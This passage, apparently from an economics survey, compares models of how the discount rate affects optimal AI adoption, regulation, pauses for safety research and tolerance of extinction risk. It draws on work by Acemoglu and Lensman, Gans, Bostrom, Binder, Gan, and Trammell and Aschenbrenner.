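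Acemoglu and Lensman think it is more realistic to assume that AI's potential damage grows with the technology, since misusing a more capable system does more harm. This is plausible for cyberattacks or disinformation. It is less clear that the harm would grow as fast as the technology for centuries, and a patient planner's answer depends on whether it does.

The appendix also covers sectors whose damage is smaller than their output. In this case too, a stuck sector eventually does better with the new technology than with the old one, and a lower ρ slows adoption but does not stop it.

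### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns about harms at the same speed whether every sector uses the new technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms show up only through use. For example, a new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change how people behave once millions of them use it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the argument in Economic Policy, concludes that if harms appear only in real use, society has a new reason to speed up adoption.

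The model has two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The planner thinks AI is harmful with probability μ and chooses what share of it to adopt in the first period. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm equals that share. The planner gives the second period β times the weight of the first (Gans writes β as δ), so a more patient planner has a higher β.

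The discount rate appears in Gans's formulas, though Gans doesn't study how it affects adoption. Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and each period lasts ten years, so β is 0.74 at ρ = 3 percent and 0.99 at ρ = 0.1 percent. If learning were impossible, the planner would adopt AI whenever μ was below 25 percent. The table shows how learning changes this limit, assuming a lab has a 50 percent chance of detecting a harm during the first period.

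| How the planner learns | Can adoption be undone? | Adopts in the first period if μ is below: ρ = 3% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By doing | yes | 37% | 40% |
| By doing, adopting fully | no | 16% | 14% |
| By doing, adopting at least partly | no | 28% | 29% |
| In the lab | yes | 25% | 25% |
| In the lab | no | 20% | 18% |

If adoption can be undone, using AI is an experiment. A planner who suspects harm pays for it in the first period and benefits in the second, by then knowing whether AI is safe. Patience gives the benefit more weight, so it speeds adoption. The limit in the first row is (1+β)b/(d+βb). (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which contradicts the payoffs it comes from.)

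If the planner learns about harms from lab research instead, and adoption can't be undone, greater patience favors slower adoption. The planner will know more in the second period whether or not it adopts now, so adopting now teaches it nothing extra and risks leaving it with a harmful technology it can't abandon. A more patient planner gives that risk more weight, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model.

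When use reveals harm but adoption can't be undone, both effects are present, and the planner often chooses partial adoption. The best share in the first period is

x = 1/2 + (b − μd)/(2βμ(d − b))

as long as this lies between 0 and 1 and is better than adopting nothing. A higher β moves x toward one half from either side. At μ = 20 percent, a planner who would adopt AI even without learning cuts first-period adoption from 72 to 67 percent when ρ falls from 3 to 0.1 percent. At μ = 27 percent, a planner who would otherwise refuse AI raises it from 43 to 45 percent. Patience makes the optimist slower and the pessimist faster, though by very little. The draft recommends some adoption up to a μ of 32 or 33 percent at these rates, but above 28 or 29 percent the planner does better by adopting nothing.

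The effect of ρ on the best pace of adoption depends on how people find out about harms and whether they can reverse course. The case for adopting quickly is strongest for harms that show up early, do limited damage and are easy to undo. Gans concentrates on job losses, misinformation and cybersecurity, which at least partly fit that description. Extinction does not fit it, because nobody would be left to use the lesson. For that risk, people have to learn from laboratory tests or from smaller failures that happen first.

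### Holding firms to the pace

Companies would adopt faster than the planner even if they had the same ρ, because they bear only part of the damage. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a tax on using the new technology can correct this. The right tax is the expected cost of the damage that the firm ignores:

tax = μλη · (ignored damage)/(ρ − g_N)

Both the tax and the ignored damage are measured in multiples of Q_N. In the first example, if a firm ignores damage equal to its yearly output, the tax is half its output at ρ = 5 percent, all of it at 4 percent and twice its output at 3.5 percent. Two regulators who agreed about the dangers but used different values of ρ could therefore set taxes that differ by a factor of four. The formula assumes that firms discount at the planner's rate. If firms are less patient, the tax has to be higher.

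Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend a limit on speed instead of a tax. Their regulator faces a firm that may know more about the technology and may be more willing to gamble with it. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose if it were in control, and it revises the cap as new evidence comes in. The firm can stay below the cap without penalty but can't exceed it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result across all the things the firm might know or want. They also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is essentially the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

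The cap depends on ρ because the regulator uses the discount factor to work out its own best path. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't show whether a higher ρ raises or lowers the cap, and their model contains effects in both directions. A patient regulator loses less by waiting, which favours a lower cap. But it also gains more from scaling up, because the information this produces is useful for many years, and that favours a higher cap. The proof that a cap works holds at any discount rate, so people with different values of ρ could agree to use a cap but disagree about its level.

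Small trials avoid part of the disagreement, because they reveal harms while exposing few people to them. Acemoglu and Lensman show that even a simple rule that lets low-damage sectors choose freely and keeps the others out until a set date does better than no regulation. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that a regulator either allow an algorithm's immediate release or require a limited trial first, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a single company's decision and finds that greater uncertainty about how good AI will become raises the value of waiting and of small pilots, but not of full deployment now. A one-year trial lowers the present value of a constant stream of benefits by only 3 percent at ρ = 3 percent, and by less at lower rates, so even a planner at that rate should accept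 a trial that has a reasonable chance of revealing a serious harm.

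## How long to wait for safer AI

A trial can show the planner whether AI is dangerous. Waiting can also make AI less dangerous if safety researchers use the time well, but that may take decades. In models of this kind of waiting, the planner usually knows today's extinction risk and how fast research will reduce it, and only has to choose an adoption date. The best date can depend heavily on ρ.

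### The waiting rule

Let yearly welfare be 1 after a successful adoption and k before it, so that k is welfare without AI as a share of welfare with it (the inverse of the k in Ord's proof). The population is constant and faces no other threat. If the planner adopts AI after τ years, everyone dies with probability δ(τ), which falls as τ rises. Expected welfare is

W(τ) = k · (1 − e^(−ρτ))/ρ + e^(−ρτ) · (1 − δ(τ))/ρ

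The first term is the welfare of the years spent waiting, and the second is the expected welfare of everything after adoption. Setting the derivative to zero gives the rule for when to stop waiting:

−δ′(τ) = ρ · [(1 − δ(τ)) − k]

The left side is how much the risk falls in one more year. The bracket on the right side is what the planner gives up by waiting that year, which is expected yearly welfare with AI minus yearly welfare without it. It is multiplied by ρ because the loss lasts one year, while the lower risk protects the whole future, which is worth 1/ρ years of welfare. The planner waits as long as the left side is larger.

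Suppose the risk is 20 percent now and falls by 10 percent a year, so δ(τ) = 0.2 · e^(−0.1τ), and k is 0.2. Waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points and gives up 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 years of welfare. At ρ = 5 percent, the future is worth 20 years of welfare, so the extra safety is worth only 0.4 years and the planner adopts at once. The extra safety is worth 0.67 years at 3 percent, just enough to justify a short wait, and 20 years at 0.1 percent.

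If the risk falls at a steady rate f, the planner adopts once it has reached

δ = (1 − k) · ρ/(ρ + f)

or immediately if it is already lower. The next table gives the results for this example and for k = 6/7, the value for a singularity with γ = 2 and no growth without AI.

| ρ | Wait if k = 0.2 | Risk at adoption | Wait if k = 6/7 | Risk at adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 20% | 14 years | 4.8% |
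| 3% | 10 months | 18% | 18 years | 3.3% |
| 1% | 10 years | 7.3% | 27 years | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 32 years | 0.8% | 50 years | 0.14% |

When k = 0.2, the planner switches to immediate adoption at ρ = 3.3 percent, but when k = 6/7, even a very impatient planner waits. In the second case, a planner who had to choose now or never would refuse the AI, because its 20 percent risk is above the acceptable 14 percent. The planner therefore loses nothing by waiting until the risk falls to 14 percent, which takes 3.4 years.

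In this model, a lower pure rate of time preference (ρ) always lengthens the wait, but only slowly. When ρ is already low, each tenfold cut adds about 23 years, because the risk takes that long to fall by a factor of ten. At ρ = 0, the future is infinitely valuable, so another year of safety research is always worth the delay and the planner never adopts.

### Growth while waiting

A constant k leaves out economic growth. The waits below are for the same 20 percent risk under Jones's assumptions: growth of 2 percent a year before adoption and 10 percent after it, v = 6, and a constant population.

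| ρ | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 years | 25 years |
| 3% | 11 years | 28 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 38 years |
| 0.1% | 33 years | 65 years |

At ρ = 0.1 percent, the log planner (γ = 1) would accept a 75 percent risk of extinction if the only alternative were never to adopt AI. If it can wait, the same planner delays adoption for 33 years, until the risk is 0.7 percent. It values the future so highly that it would take a large risk if there were no other way to reach it, but also wait a long time to reduce that risk. Whether a great future is worth a high risk therefore depends on whether AI could be adopted later at a lower one.

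With log utility, the wait is shortest when ρ is about 4 percent. It rises to 13 years when ρ is 10 percent, because a very impatient planner has little reason to adopt AI sooner for benefits that grow slowly.

### How fast research reduces the risk

The effect of ρ depends on how fast safety research will reduce the risk, which nobody knows. The next table uses the first example again, with a starting risk of 20 percent and k = 0.2, and varies the yearly fall in risk.

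| ρ | Risk falls 2% a year | 5% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | none | 1.9 years |
| 3% | none | none | 10 months | 3.4 years |
| 1% | none | 8 years | 10 years | 7 years |
| 0.1% | 83 years | 51 years | 32 years | 14 years |

When research is fast, all planners favour a pause, and their preferred waits differ by about 12 years. When research is slow, planners with ρ of 1 percent or more would not wait at all, while a planner with ρ of 0.1 percent would wait most of a century. Two people with different values of ρ will therefore disagree most about how long to wait if they both think safety research is slow.

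### Pauses in Jones's model

Houlden modifies Jones's switch-off model by spreading the danger over the years AI runs and letting consumption grow by 2 percent a year while it is off. As before, growth without AI makes the planner more cautious. If AI brings 10 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent a year, and utility is almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01), the 2 percent growth without AI cuts the best running time from 37 to 15 years at ρ = 5 percent. At ρ = 1 percent, the planner never switches the AI on.

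Houlden then considers a six-month pause before adopting an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent annual hazard. The pause lowers the hazard to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In most of the cases Houlden tries, the pause reduces welfare because the loss from delay exceeds the gain from extra safety. It raises welfare only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause cuts the hazard to 0.9 percent. The biggest gain is 3.27 percent of the value of the future, and the losses are around 0.4 percent.

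Finally, Houlden lets the planner choose how long to pause while the hazard falls by 10 or 20 percent a year. The original results suggested that the discount rate affected this choice only when γ was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had mistakenly settled on local rather than global optima. Houlden left the old table in place and published new code, which finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the table shows none.

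The figures below come from solving the model again from its stated inputs and searching over all pause lengths, for a hazard that falls by 10 percent a year. They do not come from Houlden's code, and they make pausing look somewhat better than the six-month results do.

| Curvature | Best pause at ρ = 5% | Best pause at ρ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 4 years | 31 years |
| γ = 2 | 2.5 years | 24 years |
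| γ = 3 | 3 months | 26 years |

The discount rate now matters at every curvature. When γ = 3 and ρ = 1 percent, a search could miss the optimal pause. At a hazard of 1 percent, this planner wouldn't use the AI at all, and that stays true for about the first two years of a pause. Pausing for six months or a year therefore changes nothing, so a search that tries only small changes would stop before testing longer pauses. After 26 years, the hazard is down to 0.07 percent, and running the AI for a couple of years is worthwhile.

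### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of existing people count. On this assumption, extinction matters only because it kills everyone now alive. Without superintelligence, these people have 40 years left on average, which Bostrom models as a constant mortality rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and hold everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

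If the choice is now or never and there is no discounting, launching increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400). With discounting, the earlier formula for longer lives with a fixed number of births gives a maximum acceptable risk of 61 percent at ρ = 1.5 percent, 44 percent at 3 percent and 32 percent at 5 percent.

When the launch can wait, each year of delay makes it safer, but 2.5 percent of the people it could have saved die in the meantime. With m₀ for mortality before the launch, m_AI for mortality after it and δ₀ for today's risk, Bostrom derives the best waiting time

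τ = (1/f) · ln[δ₀ · (m₀ + ρ + f)/(m₀ − m_AI)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best not to wait. The discount rate ρ appears only in the numerator, so a higher ρ always means a longer wait, whereas under the simple waiting rule it means a shorter one. The next table gives some of Bostrom's results.

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
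|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 1.7 years | 2.6 years | 3.8 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 10.4 years | 11.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 3 years | 29 years | 56 years |
| 50% | 0.1% | none | none | 142 years | 448 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 50 years | 76 years | 103 years |

With a starting risk of 5 percent, the optimal choice in the model at all four rates of time preference is to launch at once if the risk falls by 10 percent a year, and to wait seven or eight months if it falls by 50 percent. The very long waits amount to never launching, because the model counts only people alive today, and only 3 percent of them would live to see a launch in 142 years.

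Impatience lengthens the wait because the centuries of life that a successful launch would add lie mostly in the far future, while a failed launch would take away the next few decades. An impatient person gives those later centuries little weight, and so has little reason to risk dying now to reach them.

### When life after AI is also better

The direction changes if superintelligence also improves each year of life. Suppose a year after the launch is worth q times as much as a year before it. Bostrom's model then takes the same form as the simple waiting rule, with ρ + m₀ in place of ρ. The planner launches when the risk has fallen to

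δ = (1 − k) · (ρ + m₀)/(ρ + m₀ + f), where k = (ρ + m_AI)/(q · (ρ + m₀))

Here k compares a whole remaining life without AI to one with it. A higher ρ makes waiting more costly, which raises the second factor and favours an earlier launch. But it also reduces the value of a very long life, which raises k and favours a later one. Bostrom notes that the first effect wins if life after the launch is good enough. From the formula, it wins when

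q > 1 + (m₀ − m_AI)/f

If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, impatience makes an earlier launch optimal only if life afterward is at least 23 percent better. If the risk falls by 1 percent a year, life has to be 3.4 times as good. In the results for q = 2, impatience brings the launch forward in some cases and delays it in others. The column for ρ = 0 comes from the formula, and the other columns are Bostrom's.

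| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 6 months | none | none | none |
| 50% | 10% | 9.2 years | 7.7 years | 6.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 80% | 1% | 13 years | 22 years | 27 years | 31 years |

Improving life after the launch raises the risk the planner will accept, but only up to a limit. Even if that life were infinitely good, the planner would wait whenever the risk was above (ρ + m₀)/(ρ + m₀ + f), because a better chance of reaching it is worth some delay. For a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, this limit is 19 percent at ρ = 0 and 34 percent at ρ = 3 percent.

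Bostrom also allows for people who value an extra decade less if they already expect to live for centuries. When the size of this effect is based on studies of how people trade off length of life, the planner becomes somewhat more cautious. With q = 2, ρ = 3 percent and a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 6.7 to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is still 21 percent.

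### Why deaths limit the wait

In the simple waiting rule, the loss from delay shrinks toward zero along with ρ, so a very patient planner waits for decades. With k = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1 percent, the wait is 32 years. In Bostrom's model, delay still causes a loss at ρ = 0 because people die during the wait, and mortality alone acts like a discount rate of 2.5 percent. A planner who doesn't discount at all therefore launches after 8 months if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

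The size of this floor depends on how many people would die during the wait, and Bostrom's constant mortality rate overstates that number. He counts 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. That is 0.8 percent of the world's population, a third of the rate in the model. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths come late in that period, when today's children and young adults grow old. With a death rate of 0.8 percent, the undiscounted wait in the same example rises from eight months to about ten years, so the floor remains but is low enough to allow a substantial pause.

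The best length of delay also depends on whose lives count. For a planner who gives full weight to future generations, deaths during a delay are still a loss, but a limited one, while a lower risk of extinction protects everyone who will ever live. As ρ approaches zero, that protection far outweighs the deaths and the floor disappears. Bostrom leaves this perspective for later work, though he notes that *Astronomical Waste* (2003) found that even very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view if they make extinction less likely. In an online discussion of the new paper, he suggested that the view that only existing people matter may be one component of a more plausible, complex ethical view.

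Whether a ρ of zero supports a pause depends on what it means. It can support a launch within months if it means that all years of a living person's life count equally, but it supports a wait of decades if it means that all generations count equally.

The best launch date differs even among people alive today. The old and the sick may not survive a long wait, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose. Bostrom argues that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore launch sooner than one who weighs everyone equally.

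### Waiting before or after the breakthrough

Safety research will probably reduce the risk faster at some times than at others. Before advanced AI exists, researchers have to work with theory and weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help with the research. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases, before and after the system is ready to deploy, and assumes that progress is fastest at the start of the second.

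In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 percent a year for the five years until the system is ready. After that, it falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the next five years and 2 percent from then on. With ρ = 3 percent and q = 2, the best pause after the system is ready is 9 months if the risk is 20 percent today, 1.3 years if it is 50 percent and 2.2 years if it is 80 percent. Many of the best pauses across Bostrom's scenarios last either 3.6 months or 1.3 years because safety progress slows down at those points. The exact lengths therefore depend more on the assumed schedule than on discounting.

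If the planner can also speed up the first phase, it often should. In the same scenario, with a 50 percent risk today, the planner would skip the five years of slower progress, get the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the original schedule. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice assumes that the rapid safety gains will be available as soon as the system exists, however quickly people built it. If those gains depend on methods that researchers would have developed during the first phase, skipping it would lose more safety progress than the model includes.

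Bostrom tests the role of mortality by supposing that new medicines cut the annual risk of death to 1 in 1,400 as soon as the system is ready, even without a launch. In the next table, the system is ready today and safety progress then follows the same schedule.

| Risk today | Normal mortality, ρ = 3% | Very low mortality, ρ = 3% | Very low mortality, ρ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 5 months | 1.3 years |
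| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18 years | 34 years |

When hardly anyone dies during the wait, most of the loss from waiting depends on ρ, and halving ρ lengthens the pause considerably. Curing ageing without superintelligence would therefore be one of the strongest reasons to postpone superintelligence, especially for patient people. If mortality instead doubled to 1/20, for example because of wars or weapons that weaker AI had made possible, the pause at an 80 percent risk would shrink from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

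In a final version, the planner doesn't know the initial risk and runs imperfect safety tests while waiting to launch. The tests raise expected welfare by up to 3.6 percent, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by postponing it. Bostrom warns that real pauses could go wrong in ways these calculations leave out, for example by moving development into secret or military programmes or by becoming permanent, and says the results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

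### Binder's model of survival

Bostrom cites earlier work including Damon Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). Its planner wants only to maximise the probability that humanity survives, so it does not discount the future or count wealth or longer lives as benefits. The planner would deploy a superintelligence because it would protect humanity from every other threat, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. Before deployment, those threats carry an extinction hazard of h a year.

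Waiting another year raises the chance that deployment goes well but exposes humanity to the hazard h for a year longer. The best moment comes when the proportional gain in the chance of success equals h. If the deployment risk falls at a steady rate f, this means deploying once it has reached

δ = h/(h + f)

This is the simple waiting rule with k = 0 and h in place of ρ. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the planner deploys once the risk falls to 1 percent, which takes 30 years from a starting risk of 20 percent. With a background hazard of 1 percent a year, the planner accepts a 9 percent risk and waits 8 years.

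Even when ρ = 0, the optimal wait is finite in both Bostrom's model and Binder's, because individuals may die during the wait in Bostrom's and humanity may go extinct in Binder's. A person is far more likely to die in any given year than humanity is to go extinct, so the people now alive have reason to hurry when humanity as a whole does not. A government that cares mainly about its own survival also has more reason to hurry than humanity does. If it faces a 1 percent yearly chance of destruction while humanity faces 0.1 percent, it will deploy AI at nine times the risk that is best for everyone.

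### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

In Gan's model, a regulator must make two promises before knowing how productive safety research is. The first is that the monthly hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, will never exceed a ceiling. The second is that no milestone in AI development will arrive more than a fixed number of months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake. Gan asks under what conditions the regulator can keep both promises, and doesn't look for a best date.

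In this model, a lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research on stronger AI and safety research. Only safety research builds protection, so time alone doesn't reduce the danger. Part of the danger comes from having a powerful AI in use, and this part accumulates every month. Slowing down without doing more safety research therefore adds to the danger.

Gan illustrates the conflict between the two promises with numbers based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project. Without protection, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so all of them take at least 17 months. Full-speed development would take 18 months, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a total of 30. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed,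 it is impossible to keep both promises in that time.

The lab can meet both limits by doing safety research first and then following the development path it would otherwise have taken. Computing power doubles every six months in this scenario, so a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for capability research instead of half, and it can use the rest for safety. At the lowest research productivity at which this plan is sure to work, it cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. Customers get nothing for the first two years and lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. If research is as productive as assumed, the lab can start with just 7.5 months of safety research, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

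Gan reports the risk and the lost services separately and doesn't convert one into the other, so the model needs no ρ. People who disagree about discounting can accept the same results. In this example they would probably also make the same choice, because avoiding a 67 percent chance of catastrophe is worth far more than 13 percent of five years of services at any value of ρ that economists use.

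They would disagree about how strict the ceiling should be. If catastrophe ends all future welfare and yearly welfare would otherwise stay constant, lowering its probability by one percentage point is worth 0.01/ρ years of present welfare. This is about 2 months at ρ = 5 percent, 4 months at 3 percent, a year at 1 percent and 10 years at 0.1 percent. Gan takes the ceiling from existing proposals and the deadline from an estimate of the rival's position, so the model can't determine which of these valuations is right.

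The measured loss of services also depends on how far ahead the regulator looks. Under the same plan, customers lose all of the services over two years but about an eighth over five, and the share would be smaller still over a longer period. Choosing the period means judging how much later benefits count, as choosing ρ does in the other models.

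## When not adopting is also dangerous

In most of the models so far, a planner who refuses AI can expect humanity to survive forever. In Binder's, nuclear war or an engineered disease might end humanity while the planner waits. Such dangers also change how much risk a planner should accept when it must either adopt AI now or never adopt it.

Suppose the world without AI faces an extinction hazard of h a year, forever, and a successful AI would end it. If yearly welfare stays at u, the future is worth u/(ρ + h) without AI, because a constant hazard adds to the discount rate. With AI it is worth u/ρ, provided humanity survives the adoption. The planner is indifferent when (1 − δ*) · u/ρ equals u/(ρ + h), which gives

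δ* = h/(ρ + h)

A lower ρ now favours adoption because it raises the acceptable risk. For h = 0.1 percent, that risk is about 3 percent at ρ = 3 percent, 9 percent at ρ = 1 percent and 50 percent at ρ = 0.1 percent.

The calculation is the same as for longer lives, except that the risk to humanity replaces each person's risk of death. But ending the risk to humanity mostly benefits later generations, so the ethical arguments for a near-zero rate of pure time preference apply here in full.

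### How much background risk it takes

AI would also make people richer. The next table combines the two benefits, using Jones's growth rates of 2 and 10 percent, γ = 2, v = 6 and a constant population.

| ρ | Acceptable risk if h = 0 | h = 0.01% | h = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| 3% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| 1% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 2.2% | 4.2% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.6% | 51% |

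Without background risk, patience makes this planner more cautious, but with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, patience makes the planner less cautious at every rate in the table. With a hazard of 0.01 percent, the acceptable risk is lowest when ρ is about 0.5 percent and is higher on either side.

These results assume that AI ends the hazard. If AI leaves h in place, both futures are discounted at ρ + h, and only the extra wealth can justify any risk. With ρ and h both at 0.1 percent, the acceptable risk falls from 51 percent to 1 percent. If AI cuts the hazard from h₀ to h₁, the safety benefit alone justifies a risk of up to (h₀ − h₁)/(ρ + h₀). When AI halves a hazard of 0.1 percent, this benefit justifies a risk of up to 25 percent at ρ = 0.1 percent, and never more than 50 percent, whatever the value of ρ.

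The danger without AI might also fade by itself. If h starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, humanity has a 9.5 percent chance of dying out without AI. An AI that ended the danger at once would justify an extinction risk of 2.5 percent at ρ = 3 percent, 4.8 percent at 1 percent and 8.7 percent at 0.1 percent. As ρ approaches zero, the acceptable risk approaches 9.5 percent, because a fully patient planner compares only the two chances of extinction.

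A high acceptable risk is no reason to adopt AI today if it will be safer later. Suppose adoption carries a one-time risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Counting only the safety benefit, the planner should wait 33 years at ρ = 3 percent, 31 years at 1 percent and 30 years at 0.1 percent. The discount rate hardly matters because adopting and waiting are both ways to improve the chance of survival.

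### Where the hazard comes from

Very little of h can come from nature. Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019) estimated that natural extinction risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on the record of large natural catastrophes and how long mammal species typically survive. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner use this figure in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) and leave natural risk out of their calculations. An AI that eliminated natural extinction risk would justify a one-time risk of only about 0.1 percent, even at ρ = 0.1 percent.

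Estimates of human-caused risk are much higher and much less certain. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, compared with one in ten thousand from natural causes. The higher figure includes a one-in-ten risk from AI itself, which h should exclude because a world that refused AI would avoid it. Removing it leaves about 7 percent a century, or 0.08 percent a year. Ord also counts catastrophes that leave survivors but permanently ruin their prospects, so the extinction hazard would be somewhat lower.

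This is close to the 0.1 percent in the Stern Review, but *Extinction risk and longtermism* reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If Ng is right, the acceptable risk at ρ = 0.1 percent falls from 50 percent to 9 percent or less. A patient planner's answer therefore depends heavily on this figure, which nobody can measure well.

### Passing through danger faster

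If the present is dangerous, slowing down also carries risk. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) object that economists usually study risky technology as if stagnation were perfectly safe. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises the total risk of catastrophe is "typically positive and may easily be high".

The 2024 draft begins with a world in which the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Write A for the level of technology and Ȧ for the speed at which it rises. The total hazard over all time is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

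H = ∫ h(A)/Ȧ dA

Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, which halves the cumulative hazard, H. If humanity takes 100 years to get through a stretch with a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, it has an 82 percent chance of surviving. At twice the speed, it takes 50 years and the chance is 90 percent.

Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because any constant hazard eventually kills everyone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to its state in 1924. Each year might be safer than today, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and after enough repetitions one would end in disaster. Speed helps only if the hazard eventually falls toward zero fast enough to keep H finite, since otherwise extinction is certain at any steady pace.

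### How much a planner gives up for safety

To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can trade consumption for safety. Technology at level A would allow people to consume A, and the planner lets them consume a share x of it. The rest goes on safety, for example through bans on dangerous products or spending on disease monitoring. The hazard is

h = κ · A^α · x^β

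Here κ sets the overall danger, α measures how much advances in technology add to it, and β measures how much sacrificing consumption for safety reduces it. Because β is larger than α, a society that gets richer can hold its consumption constant, spend the increase on safety and become safer.

The planner should keep giving up consumption until a further 1 percent cut costs as much welfare as it saves. With consumption c = A·x, the cost is proportional to c^(1−γ). The saving is proportional to β·h·V, where V is the value of humanity's future. Once the planner sacrifices anything at all, the hazard it tolerates is therefore

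h = c^(1−γ)/(β·V)

The discount rate ρ affects the tolerated hazard through V. When γ is above 1, V approaches 1/(ρ(γ−1)) as people get rich, so a lower ρ makes the future more valuable and reduces the tolerated hazard.

The same condition explains why the hazard can rise and then fall. Poor people lose a lot of welfare when they give up consumption, so at first the planner accepts every new technology and the hazard rises. Later, extra consumption matters less and there is more to lose, so the planner accepts less risk and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

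Their example uses ρ = 2 percent, γ = 1.5 and technological growth of 2 percent a year. In it, the hazard is about 0.1 percent today, rises for another 25 years and then declines, in the long run by 0.4 percent a year. Solving the same model at other values of ρ gives the results below.

| ρ | Consumption given up today | Hazard today | Chance of never dying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 0.11% | 65% |
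| 1% | none | 0.11% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 0.065% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 62% | 0.016% | 96% |

The planner with ρ = 1 percent starts sacrificing consumption in about three years, and the one with ρ = 2 percent in 25. At ρ = 0.1 percent, the planner would already be giving up most of what people could consume. For comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, roughly a millionth of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true sacrifice is much larger, because regulation also holds back consumption and many safety measures serve other purposes.

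In this model, faster progress improves the chance of long-run survival because it shortens the time spent at each level of technology and because the prospect of a richer future leads the planner to spend more on safety now. The effect can be small. In the example with ρ = 2 percent, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of never going extinct by only 0.7 percentage points, but it also raises the chance of extinction within the next decade from 1.1 to 1.3 percent.

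Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that a higher level of technology affects safety policy and survival much as a lower ρ does. With their numbers, however, lowering ρ has a considerably larger effect. Halving ρ lowers the long-run hazard by about 43 percent, while doubling the level of technology lowers it by about 13 percent.

The curvature of utility, γ, matters more than patience for long-run survival. When γ is 1 or less, extra consumption stays so attractive that the planner never reduces the hazard fast enough. Extinction is then certain at every positive ρ, though a more patient planner delays it.

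### Danger from each advance

In the models above, the danger comes from having a technology, so it builds up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk. Other dangers come from making an advance, for example when an experiment goes wrong or a new system behaves in ways nobody expected. They call this transition risk, and Jones's one-time risk of adopting AI is an example.

Speed may have no effect on transition risk. If ten advances each carry a 1 percent chance of extinction, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving them all, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Only stopping before the last advance would lower the risk. But if people learn from each advance how to make the next one safer, rushing raises the risk. In the 2024 draft, the yearly hazard is proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the rate of technological progress. Without a safety policy, faster progress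 lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1.

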